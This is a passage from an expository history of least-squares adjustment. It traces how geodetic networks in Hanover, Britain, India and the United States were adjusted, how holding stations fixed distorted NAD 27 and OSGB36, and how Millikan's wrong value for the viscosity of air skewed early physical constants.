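Each of the four non-zero residuals is one standard error in size, so chi-squared is 4, with a redundancy of 2. If the errors follow the bell curve, sound measurements produce a value of 4 or more about one time in seven, so the surveyor has no good reason to suspect any of the lines. If he had also held D fixed at a wrong published height, chi-squared would have risen even though the measurements were the same.

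### The same answer from the misclosures

The surveyor can also leave the heights out of the calculation until the end. The network has two independent loops. Around A, B and C the measurements give 10.00 + 5.00 − 15.02 = −0.02 m. Around A, C and D they give 15.02 − 3.00 − 12.04 = −0.02 m. The residuals have to cancel these misclosures:

*v*(AB) + *v*(BC) − *v*(AC) = 0.02

*v*(AC) + *v*(CD) + *v*(DA) = 0.02

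Surveyors call these condition equations. Many sets of residuals satisfy them, and the surveyor wants the set with the smallest sum of squares. Gauss's supplement solves this with one multiplier for each condition, which he called a correlate. Each residual is the sum of the correlates of the loops that its line belongs to, with a minus sign if the loop runs along the line backwards. If the correlates are *k*₁ and *k*₂, then AB and BC both have a residual of *k*₁, CD and DA have *k*₂, and AC has *k*₂ − *k*₁. Substituting these into the conditions gives

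3*k*₁ − *k*₂ = 0.02

−*k*₁ + 3*k*₂ = 0.02

Both correlates are 0.01, so the residuals are the same as before. This method needs one equation for each unit of redundancy, while the first needs one for each unknown. The four-height network therefore needs two equations by this method and three by the first. In a big survey the difference could run to thousands.

### What the Gauss–Markov theorem assumes

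Gauss's second justification is now known as the Gauss–Markov theorem, partly after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who proved it again around 1900. According to the theorem, the least-squares estimate has the smallest variance of all estimates that are weighted sums of the measurements and are right on average.

The theorem assumes that *M* correctly describes how the measurements depend on the unknowns, that every measurement has an error that averages zero, and that the surveyor knows how precise the measurements are relative to one another and whether any of their errors are related. The errors do not have to follow the bell curve. The theorem does not rule out better estimates that are not weighted sums, and such estimates often do better when a few measurements contain gross mistakes. The median of seven readings, for instance, hardly moves if one of them is absurd.

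Surveyors had most trouble with the assumption that errors average zero. Clarke's *Geodesy* (1880) gives the longitude differences, in units of time, that French surveyors measured by telegraph between three stations on the Algerian coast. Bône to Algiers was 18 minutes 51.222 seconds, Algiers to Nemours was 19 minutes 35.119 seconds, and Bône to Nemours was 38 minutes 26.498 seconds. The first two should add up to the third, but they fell short by 0.157 seconds, although the stated errors of the three intervals combine to only about 0.02 seconds.

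A least-squares adjustment with equal weights would have removed this misclosure by adding 0.052 seconds to each of the first two intervals and subtracting 0.052 from the third. But the surveyors attributed it to the personal equation, each observer's habit of registering a star a little early or late. Correcting for this changed the intervals by +0.170, −0.170 and −0.170 seconds and reduced the misclosure to 0.013 seconds. The equal-weight adjustment would have moved the first and third intervals less than a third of the way to their corrected values and the second in the wrong direction. At that latitude, 0.17 seconds is about 64 m on the ground.

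Here the loop showed that something was wrong, but it would not reveal a staff of the wrong length. If the staff in the four-height example reads one part in a thousand too much, the adjusted heights are 10 mm too large at B and 15 mm too large at C. These errors exceed the standard errors that the adjustment reports, yet chi-squared changes by only 0.2%. Clarke wrote that constant error of this kind should be "the first and last anxiety of every observer".

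### Gauss in Hanover

Gauss had a practical reason to work on least-squares adjustment, because from 1821 he directed a triangulation of the kingdom of Hanover. It ran north from Göttingen to join the Danish survey near Hamburg, and he took its scale from a base the Danes had measured there. To make distant stations visible, he invented the heliotrope, which uses a mirror to reflect sunlight towards the observer. His largest triangle, between the Brocken, the Inselsberg and the Hoher Hagen, has sides of about 69, 85 and 107 km, and its angles should total nearly 15 arcseconds more than 180°.

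Angles need an extra step because they do not depend linearly on the coordinates. The computer (at this time a person) starts from rough coordinates and works out how much each angle would change if a station moved a little to the east or north. These rates of change go into the design matrix, and the unknowns become small corrections to the rough coordinates. If the corrections are large, he repeats the calculation from the improved positions.

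Gauss's supplement of 1826 compares least squares with the older practice. Cornelis Krayenhoff, a Dutch general, had triangulated the Netherlands in the first decade of the century and had altered his angles by judgement until the network was consistent. Gauss took nine of Krayenhoff's stations, with 27 measured angles. Nine stations need only 2 × 9 − 4 = 14 angles, so there were 13 conditions. The squares of Krayenhoff's alterations summed to 341 square arcseconds, and Gauss met the same conditions with a sum of 98. Least squares always gives the smallest possible sum, but the size of the gap shows how much unnecessary change a competent surveyor could make. Krayenhoff's typical alteration was 3.6 arcseconds, when 1.9 would have been enough.

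Solving the equations took a long time. In 1823 Gauss recommended a shortcut to his former student Christian Ludwig Gerling. The person calculating guesses values for all the unknowns, finds the equation that fits worst, corrects one unknown to satisfy it, and goes on to the next worst. Gauss said he could do this half asleep or while thinking of other things.

### The Principal Triangulation of Great Britain

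After Roy's death the Board of Ordnance, the department responsible for military supplies and maps, extended his triangles across all of Great Britain and Ireland from 1791 to 1853. Alexander Clarke then adjusted the network and wrote the 1858 report, *Ordnance trigonometrical survey of Great Britain and Ireland*.

This survey was a dense web, whereas Roy's had been a fairly narrow chain. According to the 1860 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, observers usually sighted every other principal station they could see and measured each angle many times. With the extra sightings, Clarke could detect equal and opposite errors in a triangle's angles, which in a simple chain stay hidden until the surveyor reaches the next base.

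Suppose that three triangles meet at a central station O and surround it. The surveyor starts from the side OP and computes OQ, then OR, and then OP again. The requirement that the final length of OP equal the starting length is a side equation. Suppose also that the outer angles are all exactly 30°, but the observer measures the two in each triangle as 30°00′05″ and 29°59′55″, in the same order each time. The angles of each triangle still add up to 180°, and the angles at O still add up to 360°. But the computed length of OP differs from the starting length by 252 parts per million, which is 7.6 m on a side of 30 km.

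Clarke's report shows how conditions accumulate as the computers add stations one at a time. Two bearings from known stations are enough to place a new point, F. The angle observed at F closes a triangle and gives one condition. Observers also sighted in both directions between F and two other stations, and each of these lines gives an angle equation and a side equation, so F adds five conditions in all. The next point adds four. One of these comes from a line observed in only one direction, which gives a side equation but no angle equation because the angle at the far end is missing.

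The whole network had 218 stations and 1,554 observed directions. Observers set up instruments at 202 of the stations, and at each one the direction of the instrument's zero mark was unknown. The coordinates add 2 × 218 − 4 = 432 more unknowns. That leaves 1,554 − 202 − 432 = 920 conditions.

Nobody could solve 920 equations together by hand. Eliminating the unknowns from *n* normal equations takes about *n*³ ÷ 6 multiplications, so doubling the number of equations multiplies the work by eight. For 920 equations that is about 130 million multiplications. Many coefficients would have been zero, which saves work, but not enough. Clarke divided the network into 21 blocks, the largest of which had 77 conditions and needed about 76,000 multiplications. The human computers adjusted one block, carried its corrections into the equations of the next, and adjusted what was left. An average of eight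 people worked on this for two and a half years, doing everything twice.

When a surveyor adjusts a network in blocks, the result depends on the order. In the example of the four heights, if he adjusts the loop A–B–C first and then holds C fixed while he adjusts A–C–D, he gets 10.007 m for B, 15.013 m for C and 12.027 m for D. If he starts with the other loop, he gets 10.013, 15.027 and 12.033 m. The two values for C differ by 13 mm, nearly twice its standard error, and the correct value lies halfway between them. Chi-squared is 4.9 in both cases, compared with 4 for the full adjustment. Measurements in the second block have no effect on the corrections made in the first, so the second block receives corrections that should have been spread over both.

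Clarke's scale came mainly from two bases, one on Salisbury Plain and the other beside Lough Foyle in the north of Ireland, more than 500 km away. When the length of one was computed from the other through the triangles, it differed from the measured length by 0.4178 ft (about 5 inches), or some 11 parts in a million. Angle errors of one arcsecond would produce about the same discrepancy over eight equilateral triangles. The human computers used a mean base, which left a discrepancy of about 2½ inches at each base.

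Surveyors measured both bases with the same apparatus, a set of brass and iron bars that Thomas Colby had designed to keep their length when the temperature changed, so the agreement could not test the length of the bars. The old base on Hounslow Heath is a more useful check because surveyors had measured it with steel chains. It agreed with the triangulation to 0.173 ft, about 2 inches or 6 parts in a million, after allowance for the different standards of length. In 1909 the Ordnance Survey measured another base at Lossiemouth in Scotland with tapes of invar, an alloy that hardly expands with heat, and again found satisfactory agreement.

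Clarke gives a comparable result for Algeria. Two bases of about 10 km, near opposite ends of the country and connected by 88 triangles, agreed to about 16 inches, or 41 parts in a million. Eighty-eight equilateral triangles with angle errors of one arcsecond would typically give a discrepancy of 37 parts in a million.

### Joining pendulum measurements

In the same book Clarke applied least squares to a set of pendulum measurements with several separate datums. A pendulum swings faster where gravity is stronger, and gravity increases towards the poles at a rate that depends on how flattened the Earth is. Nineteenth-century expeditions carried pendulums round the world and counted the vibrations per day at each stop. A single count gives little information about gravity because it also depends on the pendulum's length, but counts of the same pendulum at two places give the ratio of gravity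 at those places. Each series of counts is therefore a network of relative measurements with a datum defect of one.

Clarke had six series of pendulum observations, including an English, an Indian and a Russian one. He solved for the Earth's flattening, which all the series share, and one constant for each series. With no links between the series, the adjustment gave a flattening of 1/288.7. He could remove a constant wherever observations connected two series. John Goldingham's observations at London and Madras joined the English series to the Indian one. The Russian pendulums had travelled to India and ended up at Kew, near London, which joined those two series rather weakly.

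| Links used | Series constants left | Flattening |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 1/288.7 |
| English and Indian | 5 | 1/292.2 |
| Indian and Russian | 5 | 1/293.3 |
| all three joined | 4 | 1/294.0 |

Clarke rejected the first solution because it gave implausibly different values for gravity in London and at Kew. In the English series, gravity in London was below normal by 0.91 vibrations a day. In the Indian series, gravity at Kew was above normal by 5.15. The two places are ten miles apart and at nearly the same latitude, so a difference of six vibrations was not credible, and the fault had to lie in the separate constants. He also checked the ratios round a loop from London through Madras, Kew and St Petersburg to Greenwich. The result agreed with the starting value to within a small fraction of a vibration, though he admitted that the true difference between London and Greenwich was uncertain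 by perhaps half a vibration.

Clarke settled on 1/292.2 for the Earth's flattening, close to the value he had obtained from measured arcs. He gave the denominator a probable error of 1.5, meaning an even chance that the truth lay within that distance. The modern value is 1/298.3, about four probable errors away. Clarke had warned that his probable error was too small because he had left some stations out of the calculation. One was Moré, high in the Himalayas, where the corrected pendulum count was 22 vibrations a day below normal. The adjustment treated such irregularities as random scatter, although his own table showed a pattern, with gravity weak near the Himalayas and strong on many oceanic islands.

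### The Great Trigonometrical Survey of India

The Indian pendulum stations belonged to a survey that the East India Company had begun near Madras in 1802. Its surveyors covered the country with a grid of triangle chains running north–south and east–west. They measured ten bases with Colby's bars between 1831 and 1869. According to the Whipple Museum in Cambridge, their largest theodolites had a horizontal circle three feet across, weighed over half a tonne and needed a dozen men to carry them.

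A grid of chains forms closed circuits, and each circuit adds four conditions to those inside its triangles. A surveyor who carries a latitude, a longitude, a direction and a length around the circuit should end with the values he started from. Angles alone do not fix these four quantities in a plane network, so any drift in them along the chains goes unnoticed until a circuit closes. The first base sets the scale, and each additional base adds a condition that checks it.

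A single adjustment of all this would have meant solving about 4,000 equations in 9,230 unknowns, which were the corrections to the observed angles. By the same rule, solving 4,000 equations takes more than 10 billion multiplications. A clerk who did one a minute for eight hours a day, 300 days a year, would do 144,000 a year.

James Walker, who ran the survey in its last decades, divided the triangulation into sections instead. The five main ones were four large quadrilaterals and a triangle, each containing several chains and some of the bases. The computers could start on a section as soon as the fieldwork there was complete. Neighbouring sections share a chain along their border, and whichever section the computers reduced first fixed that chain for the other. They therefore began with the sections with the best chains, so that older and poorer work could not distort them. Much of the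 older work lay in the north-east and south-west quadrilaterals, so these had to wait for their neighbours. The simultaneous reduction of the south-west quadrilateral appeared only in 1890, in the fourteenth volume of the *Account of the operations of the Great trigonometrical survey of India*.

The computers also treated the bases as free from error. Strictly, a base is a measurement and should have its own weight and correction. This matters when only a few triangles separate two bases, because the triangles may then give the ratio of the bases' lengths about as well as the measuring bars do. In India long chains separated the bases, and after comparing the likely errors, the surveyors decided that those of the bases were small enough to ignore. This was reasonable for random errors and saved work, but a base treated as exact can never have a residual. If one of the ten had been badly wrong,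 the adjustment would have changed the angles to fit it.

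## Networks distorted by points held fixed, 1927 to the 1960s

The computers in India treated ten measured bases as exact. American surveyors went further and treated the positions of thousands of stations as exact, although they had computed those positions through chains of triangles across the country, in which errors accumulated. When a new survey disagreed with the old positions, they adjusted the new survey to fit. By the 1960s, a careful survey from one official station to another could disagree with the official positions by as much as a metre in 15 km.

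### The last arc in the loop

The U.S. Coast and Geodetic Survey built the national network from arcs, which are long chains of triangles. The longest ran about 4,400 km along the 39th parallel from New Jersey to California and took from 1871 to 1897 to complete. The agency adopted a national datum when the network was little more than a few arcs joining the two coasts. Later arcs crossed the older ones and formed loops, and each loop had a misclosure.

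Oscar Adams, the agency's senior mathematician, writes in *The Bowie Method of Triangulation Adjustment* (1930) that the computers put each of these misclosures entirely into whichever arc completed the loop and left the other arcs unchanged. Suppose a 1,600 km loop misses closing by 8 m, and its last arc is 200 km long. If the computers spread the discrepancy evenly along the loop, the last arc takes 1 m. If they put it all into the last arc, that arc takes 8 m, or one part in 25,000 of its length. Its published positions will then be poor even if its angles were excellent.

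The agency knew this was a bad rule, but the alternative was to readjust every arc each time a loop closed and issue new positions to everyone who had used the old ones. The agency decided to wait until the main arcs were complete and then adjust them together. By 1926 the western half of the country was ready to be adjusted. The work was also urgent, because an arc up the coast of British Columbia into Alaska needed a reliable starting line in the state of Washington.

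### Meades Ranch

For the North American Datum of 1927 (NAD 27), the agency had to fix the four quantities that angles leave free. It fixed the two shifts by keeping the existing latitude and longitude of a single station, Meades Ranch in Kansas, near the geographical centre of the United States. John Hayford, an earlier head of the agency's geodetic work, had compared positions from the stars with positions from the triangles at many stations and chosen values that made the sum of the squared differences nearly as small as possible.

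The scale came from measured bases, 50 of them in the western half. The orientation came from 74 Laplace azimuths, which are bearings found from the stars and corrected for the local tilt of the plumb line. To make the correction, the observer also finds the longitude from the stars and compares it with the longitude computed through the triangles. The error in the bearing is the difference between the two longitudes multiplied by the sine of the latitude. At Meades Ranch, 39° north, a difference of 10 arcseconds in longitude means a bearing error of 6.3 arcseconds, which would shift the end of a 100 km line by 3 m. The older arcs had no such control, and Adams says they tended to drift off course.

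### The Bowie method

A full least-squares adjustment of the western half would have required solving more than 3,000 simultaneous equations. That would take about 4.5 billion multiplications by the *n*³ ÷ 6 rule, before any saving from zero coefficients. In 1924 William Bowie, head of the agency's geodesy division, proposed treating the network like a set of levelled heights, and Adams worked out the mathematics.

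The computers began where arcs crossed. At each crossing they marked off a small group of triangles, called a junction figure, choosing it so that, if possible, each arc left it through a single line. Ideally the figure contained a base and a Laplace azimuth. If it lacked either, they calculated the missing length or bearing from the nearest bases or azimuths in the surrounding arcs and took a weighted average of the results. They then adjusted the figure by itself, which gave the length and bearing of every line where an arc joined it.

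Next they adjusted each section, the stretch of arc between two junction figures, to agree with the lengths and bearings at its two ends. They did not yet require it to arrive at any particular latitude or longitude. The adjusted section gave the differences in latitude and longitude between a point in one junction figure and a point in the next.

These differences correspond to the height differences in a levelling network. The sections are the lines between junction points, and every junction point has an unknown latitude except Meades Ranch, whose value everyone accepts. The western half had 42 sections joining 27 junction points, including Meades Ranch. That gives 42 observed differences for 26 unknowns in latitude and the same in longitude, or 84 observations for 52 unknowns. Twenty-six sections would have been enough to connect all the points, so latitude and longitude each had a redundancy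 of 16, one for each loop.

Adams weighted each section in inverse proportion to its length. This is the right weight if errors along an arc are independent, because the variance of the accumulated error then grows in proportion to distance.

Adams's worked example is the section between Donna and Peters, two stations in southern Texas about 420 km apart. The difference in position computed directly through this section disagreed with the one computed the other way round the loop by 23.0 ft in latitude and 8.8 ft in longitude, or 7.5 m in all. If the loop had stood alone and been 1,700 km long, the section would have been assigned about a quarter of this discrepancy, or 1.9 m. But the western loops shared sides, so adjusting one changed its neighbours, and Adams had to solve for all 26 points together.

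Once they had the junction points, the computers worked out the other positions in each junction figure and corrected the Laplace azimuths for the small changes in longitude. Finally they adjusted each section again, this time also making it fit the positions at its ends.

The equations for latitude and longitude have the same coefficients, so one elimination solved both sets. With 26 unknowns, the elimination takes about 3,000 multiplications. Most of the effort went into the figures and sections, which eight to twelve mathematicians could adjust at the same time. The whole western adjustment took 3,800 working days of seven hours, with 2,200 spent finding the junction points and 1,600 fitting the sections between them.

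The computers then fitted the eastern half to the western half, keeping every junction point along the 98th meridian at the position just computed for it. The work took from 1927 to 1932.

The method is only approximately a least-squares adjustment, because it ignores the correlation between errors in latitude and longitude and does not let the junction figures change shape. *North American Datum of 1983* (Schwarz 1989), a history of the project that replaced the datum, reports a guess that redoing the calculation with modern methods would move positions by at most 0.01 arcseconds, about 30 cm. Geodesists also do not think that adjusting the west before the east did much harm. In 1930 Adams was satisfied that the parts fitted together "without undue strain" and that any short arc added later should fit with a comparatively small misclosure.

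### New surveys between old points

The serious distortion came afterwards. The 1927 network was a set of very large loops around unsurveyed country, and most later surveys filled in the gaps. Because nobody wanted to change the published positions, the agency went back to putting whole misclosures into the newest arc, a practice whose effects it had just spent five years removing.

Schwarz illustrates the problem with a loop ABCD from the 1927 adjustment. Years later, surveyors observe a new chain of triangles across the loop, from E on side AB to G on side CD. They keep E and G at their published positions and fit the new chain between them. But no one had previously surveyed directly from E to G, so their relative position came from the surveys around the loop, through B and C.

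For example, suppose that AB and CD are 600 km long, the other two sides are 200 km, and E and G are the midpoints of the long sides. The new chain from E to G is then 200 km long, while the old route is 800 km in either direction. Suppose also that the typical error of an arc is 1 m after 100 km and grows with the square root of the distance, as Adams assumed in his weights. The typical error is then 1.4 m for the new chain and 2.8 m for each long route. The 1927 adjustment in effect averaged the two long routes, which reduces the error in the published position of G relative to E to 2.0 m, still more than the new chain's 1.4 m.

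If the chain and the published positions differ by 3 m, least squares divides the difference in proportion to the variances. The share that belongs to the new chain is

*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *S*²)

where *s* is the typical error of the chain and *S* that of the old relative position. Here it is 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or one third, so the chain should change by 1 m and the old positions by 2 m. Keeping E and G fixed means that the chain changes by 3 m.

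The effect is more surprising for a new station, I, halfway along the chain. The table gives the typical error of I's position relative to E.

| How the computers place I | Error that the calculation reports | Actual typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep E and G at their published positions | 0.71 m | 1.22 m |
| Start from E and ignore G | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| Adjust the old and new measurements together | 0.91 m | 0.91 m |

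Forcing the chain to end at the published position of G makes the position of I less accurate than leaving G out. It also produces the smallest reported error, because the calculation treats the position of G relative to E as perfect. A realistic error estimate would have required the covariances of the old coordinates, which the computers could not calculate for a continental network with the tools they had.

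New surveys then started from stations like I. If I is 1.2 m out of place and another station 30 km away is correct, a line of measurements between them has to absorb 1.2 m in 30 km, or one part in 25,000. Over 10 km, the same error is about one part in 8,000. Filling in the network brought official stations closer together without making their positions more accurate, so the same errors became a larger fraction of the distance between them.

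Surveyors also had little idea where problems would appear. Many times after 1940, they set up supplementary stations close to marks from other projects without connecting the two. Two marks within sight of each other could then be connected only through a chain of measurements hundreds of kilometres long. Dewhurst's *NADCON* (1990), a paper on converting NAD 27 coordinates to the datum that replaced it, describes those coordinates as obtained in layers and puts the local distortions at around 10 m.

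To limit the distortion, the Coast and Geodetic Survey had by 1958 raised its minimum standard for first-order triangulation, the most accurate class, from 1 part in 25,000 to 1 part in 50,000. This made new surveys more expensive but did not correct errors in the old positions. In the example above, halving the error of the new chain reduces the typical gap between chain and published positions only from 2.4 m to 2.1 m. When a misclosure was too large to hide, the agency stopped holding the end points fixed and readjusted part of the old network. It then had to tell people that positions they were already using had changed.

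### Smaller faults, and a station in Michigan

Some of the errors were in the 1927 network itself. It had too few bases and azimuths, because these were the hardest observations to make. The people who computed it had left out the surveys along the Atlantic coast. During the Second World War, surveyors connected Alaska to the network by a single arc along the Alaska Highway. Earthquakes and slow movement along faults had also shifted stations in California and Alaska, so even perfect published positions there would have gone out of date.

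The older surveys also included many traverses, in which surveyors measure the length of every line and the angle at every turn along one route. Timber for tall observing towers had become too expensive during the First World War, so between 1917 and 1926 the agency ran several thousand miles of traverse along railways and roads in the flat and wooded parts of the South and Midwest. Early tests suggested that traverse was as accurate as triangulation, but a traverse has no triangles whose angles could be checked along the way, and surveyors found several blunders in the old lines as the network filled in. The agency mostly went back to triangulation after one of its surveyors, Jasper Bilby, designed a portable steel tower in 1926.

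Another error affected whole regions. Surveyors converted their measured distances to sea level, but they computed positions on an ellipsoid, a smooth, flattened sphere that approximates the Earth's shape. Sea level, extended under the land, is above this ellipsoid in some places and below it in others. Where the two surfaces are 10 m apart, every distance is wrong by a proportion equal to 10 m divided by the Earth's radius, or 1.6 parts in a million. That is about 2 cm over 15 km, which is easy to miss, but 1.6 m over 1,000 km. The proportion is the same for all the lines in a region, so the triangles still close. Hayford's choice for Meades Ranch kept the gap between the surfaces small but did not remove it.

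In Michigan, the computers instead made the mistake of leaving a station free when they had intended to hold it fixed. The station was in the north of the state and belonged to the survey of the border with Canada. Somebody noticed this after the computers had completed the eastern half but before the agency had published it. The mistake caused a discrepancy of about 10 m in latitude.

The residuals in the adjustment would not have revealed the omission, because a station left free takes whatever position the triangles give it. The discrepancy appears only when someone compares that position with the one from the border survey, and the comparison does not show which is more accurate. The agency later readjusted part of the network in Minnesota, Wisconsin and Michigan, which corrected most of the discrepancy but left small effects throughout the network.

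### How surveyors found the fault

For decades local surveyors used the official stations as a standard. They started a job at one station, ended it at another, and attributed any misclosure to errors in their own work. This was sensible while their instruments were much less accurate than those of the national survey.

In the 1950s and 1960s surveyors began buying electronic distance meters, which send light or radio waves to the far end of a line and calculate its length from the returning signal. They could now directly check the distance between two official stations, which the agency had usually inferred through many triangles. They occasionally found misclosures of 1 m in 15 km, or 67 parts in a million, which the new instruments and ordinary good practice could not plausibly explain. By this time many users needed positions good to 1 part in 100,000, or 15 cm over the same distance.

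A single misclosure could not show whether the new survey or the old positions were at fault, but the residuals gave a clue. When surveys were forced to fit the official stations, the residuals were often large and followed a regular pattern, which random errors would not produce. Formal tests for locating a bad measurement came into use only from the late 1960s.

Some surveyors refused to distort their measurements to fit the published positions and kept their work on a local datum, so a great deal of excellent surveying never entered the national network. Others altered the published coordinates to suit their own data, which often led to serious trouble when somebody surveyed the land next door. El Paso, Texas, had based its land records on five separate reference systems, which interfered with basic services and the upkeep of public utilities.

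The agency had the same difficulty with its own surveys of cities. When a new urban survey did not fit, the agency readjusted the surrounding network along with the new data, which spread the discrepancy over a wider area. The distortion reappeared at the edge of that area when later surveys arrived. As the areas that needed readjustment grew, publication fell behind, and the agency let people use preliminary positions. Schwarz reports that the confusion led to lawsuits over land boundaries.

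Satellites gave the clearest evidence. As a satellite passes overhead, the frequency of its radio signal appears to fall. An operator who records the change and knows the satellite's orbit can calculate the receiver's position without triangulation on the ground. Around 1970 the Department of Defense tested portable receivers that worked this way, partly by comparing their positions with NAD 27 coordinates. The two differed by almost 10 m in places. The receivers' positions were good to about 1 m, according to Dewhurst, and other evidence also favoured them. Geodesists stopped checking satellite positions against NAD 27 and began using them to find its distortions.

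In 1967 the head of the agency's geodesy division sent questionnaires to other federal agencies, private firms and universities to gather support for a new adjustment. By then it was widely accepted that local repairs would not be enough, and from 1974 the agency's successor readjusted the continent's measurements in a single calculation.

### The retriangulation of Great Britain

The British network had a milder form of the same problem. Yorkshire was the last of the 21 blocks in Clarke's adjustment, and by the time his computers reached it, they had already adjusted the triangulation on every side.

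In 1929 the Ordnance Survey readjusted the Yorkshire block, adding a few lines and five stations that Clarke had left out and changing which boundary values it held fixed. According to the Ordnance Survey's *The History of the Retriangulation of Great Britain* (1967), some lines turned by as much as 7 arcseconds relative to others, which is 1.9 m on a line of 56 km. The book acknowledges that Yorkshire was a severe test, but concludes that local errors in the old network were far larger than its overall error. The Lossiemouth base of 1909 had agreed with the triangulation to 1 part in 60,000, but such a check can miss local errors that cancel over a long distance.

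The triangles used for detailed mapping were in a worse state. Each county or group of counties had its own survey, with its own projection and origin, and nobody had tied these surveys rigorously to the main network. The surveyors had marked their stations with buried stones, which could be difficult to find again. Some descriptions consisted only of a note that a Mr Brown, who lived in the cottage at the foot of the hill, knew where the stone was.

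In 1935 the Ordnance Survey decided to observe the whole country again. It adjusted the new angles in seven blocks, producing the datum OSGB36 (Ordnance Survey Great Britain 1936). To stay close to the existing maps, it took the new network's position, orientation and scale from the old one, using the average of the old positions of 11 stations, which ran from Dunnose on the Isle of Wight to Great Whernside in Yorkshire.

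Fitting a network to an average in this way distorts it less than forcing it through fixed points. The computers can shift, turn and rescale the new network as a whole until it lies as close as possible to the old positions, without changing its shape. An error at one old station has little effect on the result, but an error in the old network's scale passes into the new one in full.

Surveyors taped a base on the Ridgeway in southern England in 1937 and another at Lossiemouth in 1938. After the war they taped the Ridgeway again, added a base in Caithness and tried out electronic instruments. But none of these new lengths set the network's scale. Ordnance Survey's *National Grid and the OSGB36 TRF*, a current guide to its coordinates, gives the resulting error as about 20 m over the length of the country, or 20 parts in a million.

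This is nearly twice the disagreement between Clarke's two main bases. Comparing those bases could not have revealed an error in the bars used to measure both. The choice of stations may also have contributed. Dunnose and Great Whernside are only about 400 km apart, in a country roughly 1,000 km long, so an error of 8 m in the old distance between them would make the length of Britain wrong by 20 m.

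The guide traces the scale to a single length that William Roy measured on Hounslow Heath in 1784. This seems to be a mistake, because both the 1967 history and Clarke's own report take the scale from a mean of Clarke's two main bases.

An error of 20 parts per million is 30 cm over 15 km, compared with the 1 m that American surveyors sometimes found. A surveyor can remove the part of it that is the same everywhere by multiplying every distance by one number, but the American errors varied from place to place, so no single correction would remove them.

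The Ordnance Survey still built its network in layers. It based 2,695 secondary stations on 326 primary ones, then added more than 19,000 of lower order. The guide gives the expected error of a secondary station as 6 cm relative to others within a circle 15 km across. It lists primary stations as "error free", which is true only by definition, because their positions were the standard for all the others. The same guide acknowledges that OSGB36 contains real distortions. Since 2002 the Ordnance Survey has defined its grid by satellite positions and a published transformation instead of the old pillars. The transformation reproduces the distortions, so coordinates already in use did not have to change.

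## One wrong value for the viscosity of air and the early constants of physics, 1913 to 1986

The fundamental constants of physics form a network much like a set of levelled heights. Most experiments give a ratio or a product of several constants, such as the charge of the electron, its mass and Planck's constant (which relates the energy of light to its frequency), so a physicist who wants one of them has to combine results. In the early twentieth century physicists usually started from the charge of the electron, which Robert Millikan had measured in Chicago. The value he published in 1913 was about 0.6% too low, mainly because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. For some twenty years this error passed into most of the other constants.

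### Constants as heights

When light strikes a metal it knocks electrons out, and the voltage needed to stop them rises linearly with the light's frequency. The slope of that line is *h*/*e*, where *h* is Planck's constant and *e* is the electron's charge. Measuring how much a magnetic field bends a beam of electrons gives *e*/*m*, where *m* is the electron's mass. Electroplating gives the Faraday constant *F*, the charge needed to deposit one mole of silver. *F* equals *e* times Avogadro's number *N*, the number of atoms in a mole.

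Logarithms turn these ratios into differences. The logarithm of *h*/*e* is the logarithm of *h* minus the logarithm of *e*, just as a levelled line gives the height of one point minus the height of another. Jesse DuMond, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, worked out a geometrical version of this idea in 1939. He explains in *Pilgrims' Progress in Search of the Fundamental Constants* that each set of values for *e*, *m* and *h* is a point in space, and each experiment restricts that point to a surface. Over the small range in dispute, the surfaces are nearly flat. Three planes usually meet at one point, but several of the best experiments of the day gave planes all parallel to a single line, so they could not fix a point.

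The table shows why. It gives the change in each measured combination if all three constants are 1% larger than supposed.

| Measured combination | Change |
|---|---|
| *h*/*e* | none |
| *e*/*m* | none |
| *h*/*m* | none |
| *e*²/(*mh*) | none |
| *h*/√(*em*) | none |
| *me*⁴/*h*³ | 2% |
| *e* alone | 1% |

No number of measurements of the first five combinations could determine one common factor. Surveyors would call this a datum defect of one. The sixth combination removes the defect. Physicists get this combination from the Rydberg constant, which they knew very accurately and which sets the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits.

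Physicists could therefore have calculated *e* without any oil drops, from the Rydberg constant, *e*/*m* and *h*/*e*. But the calculated *e* varies as the 3/2 power of *h*/*e*, which Millikan's light experiment had measured to about 0.5%, so the uncertainty in *e* would have been about 0.75%. That was too large to reveal an error of 0.6%, so the direct measurement of *e* remained the anchor.

### The oil drops

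Millikan sprayed tiny oil drops between two horizontal metal plates and timed individual drops through a microscope. With the voltage off, a drop falls at a steady speed *v*₁, at which air resistance balances its weight. With the voltage on, the electric force pulls it upwards at a speed *v*₂. For a small sphere of radius *a* moving at speed *v* through air of viscosity *η*, the resistance is 6π*ηav*.

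He could not see the drops well enough to measure their size, so he calculated the radius from the speed of fall. If *ρ* is the density of the oil (less that of the air) and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, setting the weight equal to the resistance gives

*a* = √(9*ηv*₁ ÷ 2*ρg*)

The charge on the drop is then

*q* = 6π*ηa* × (*v*₁ + *v*₂) ÷ *E*

where *E* is the strength of the electric field. Viscosity enters the second formula directly and again through the radius, as a square root, so the charge varies as *η* to the power 3/2. If the viscosity is 0.4% too low, the charge comes out at 0.996 to the power 3/2, or 0.994, of its true value. (Very small drops also need a correction for slipping between the air molecules, which hardly changes this result.)

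In 1913 Millikan gave the electron's charge as 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with an uncertainty of 0.003 × 10⁻¹⁹. He repeated the work and in 1917 obtained the same value, with the uncertainty reduced to 0.0017 × 10⁻¹⁹. The modern value is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, so his error was about three times the first uncertainty and six times the second. The American Institute of Physics puts the error at 0.5% and attributes most of it to a "plausible but wrong value" for the viscosity of air.

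Millikan could not have found the mistake by timing more drops. The wrong viscosity changed every charge by the same factor, as a measuring rod of the wrong length changes every distance. The charges therefore still came out as whole-number multiples of one unit, even though the unit itself was wrong.

### Where the error went

The error in *e* carried over, in varying amounts, to every constant that physicists calculated from it. The table shows the resulting errors when *e* is 0.61% too low and every other measurement is perfect.

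| Quantity | Measured with | Varies as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avogadro's number | the Faraday constant | 1/*e* | +0.6% |
| Mass of the electron | *e*/*m* | *e* | −0.6% |
| Planck's constant | electrons that light knocks out of metal | *e* | −0.6% |
| Planck's constant | the heat that a hot body radiates | *e* to the power 4/3 | −0.8% |
| Planck's constant | the Rydberg constant and *e*/*m* | *e* to the power 5/3 | −1.0% |
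| Spacing of atoms in a crystal | density and atomic weight | cube root of *e* | −0.2% |

The three routes to Planck's constant would have disagreed by up to 0.4%. Measurements in the 1920s were imprecise enough that a careful physicist could attribute this to ordinary error and take an average, though better measurements would have shown that something was wrong.

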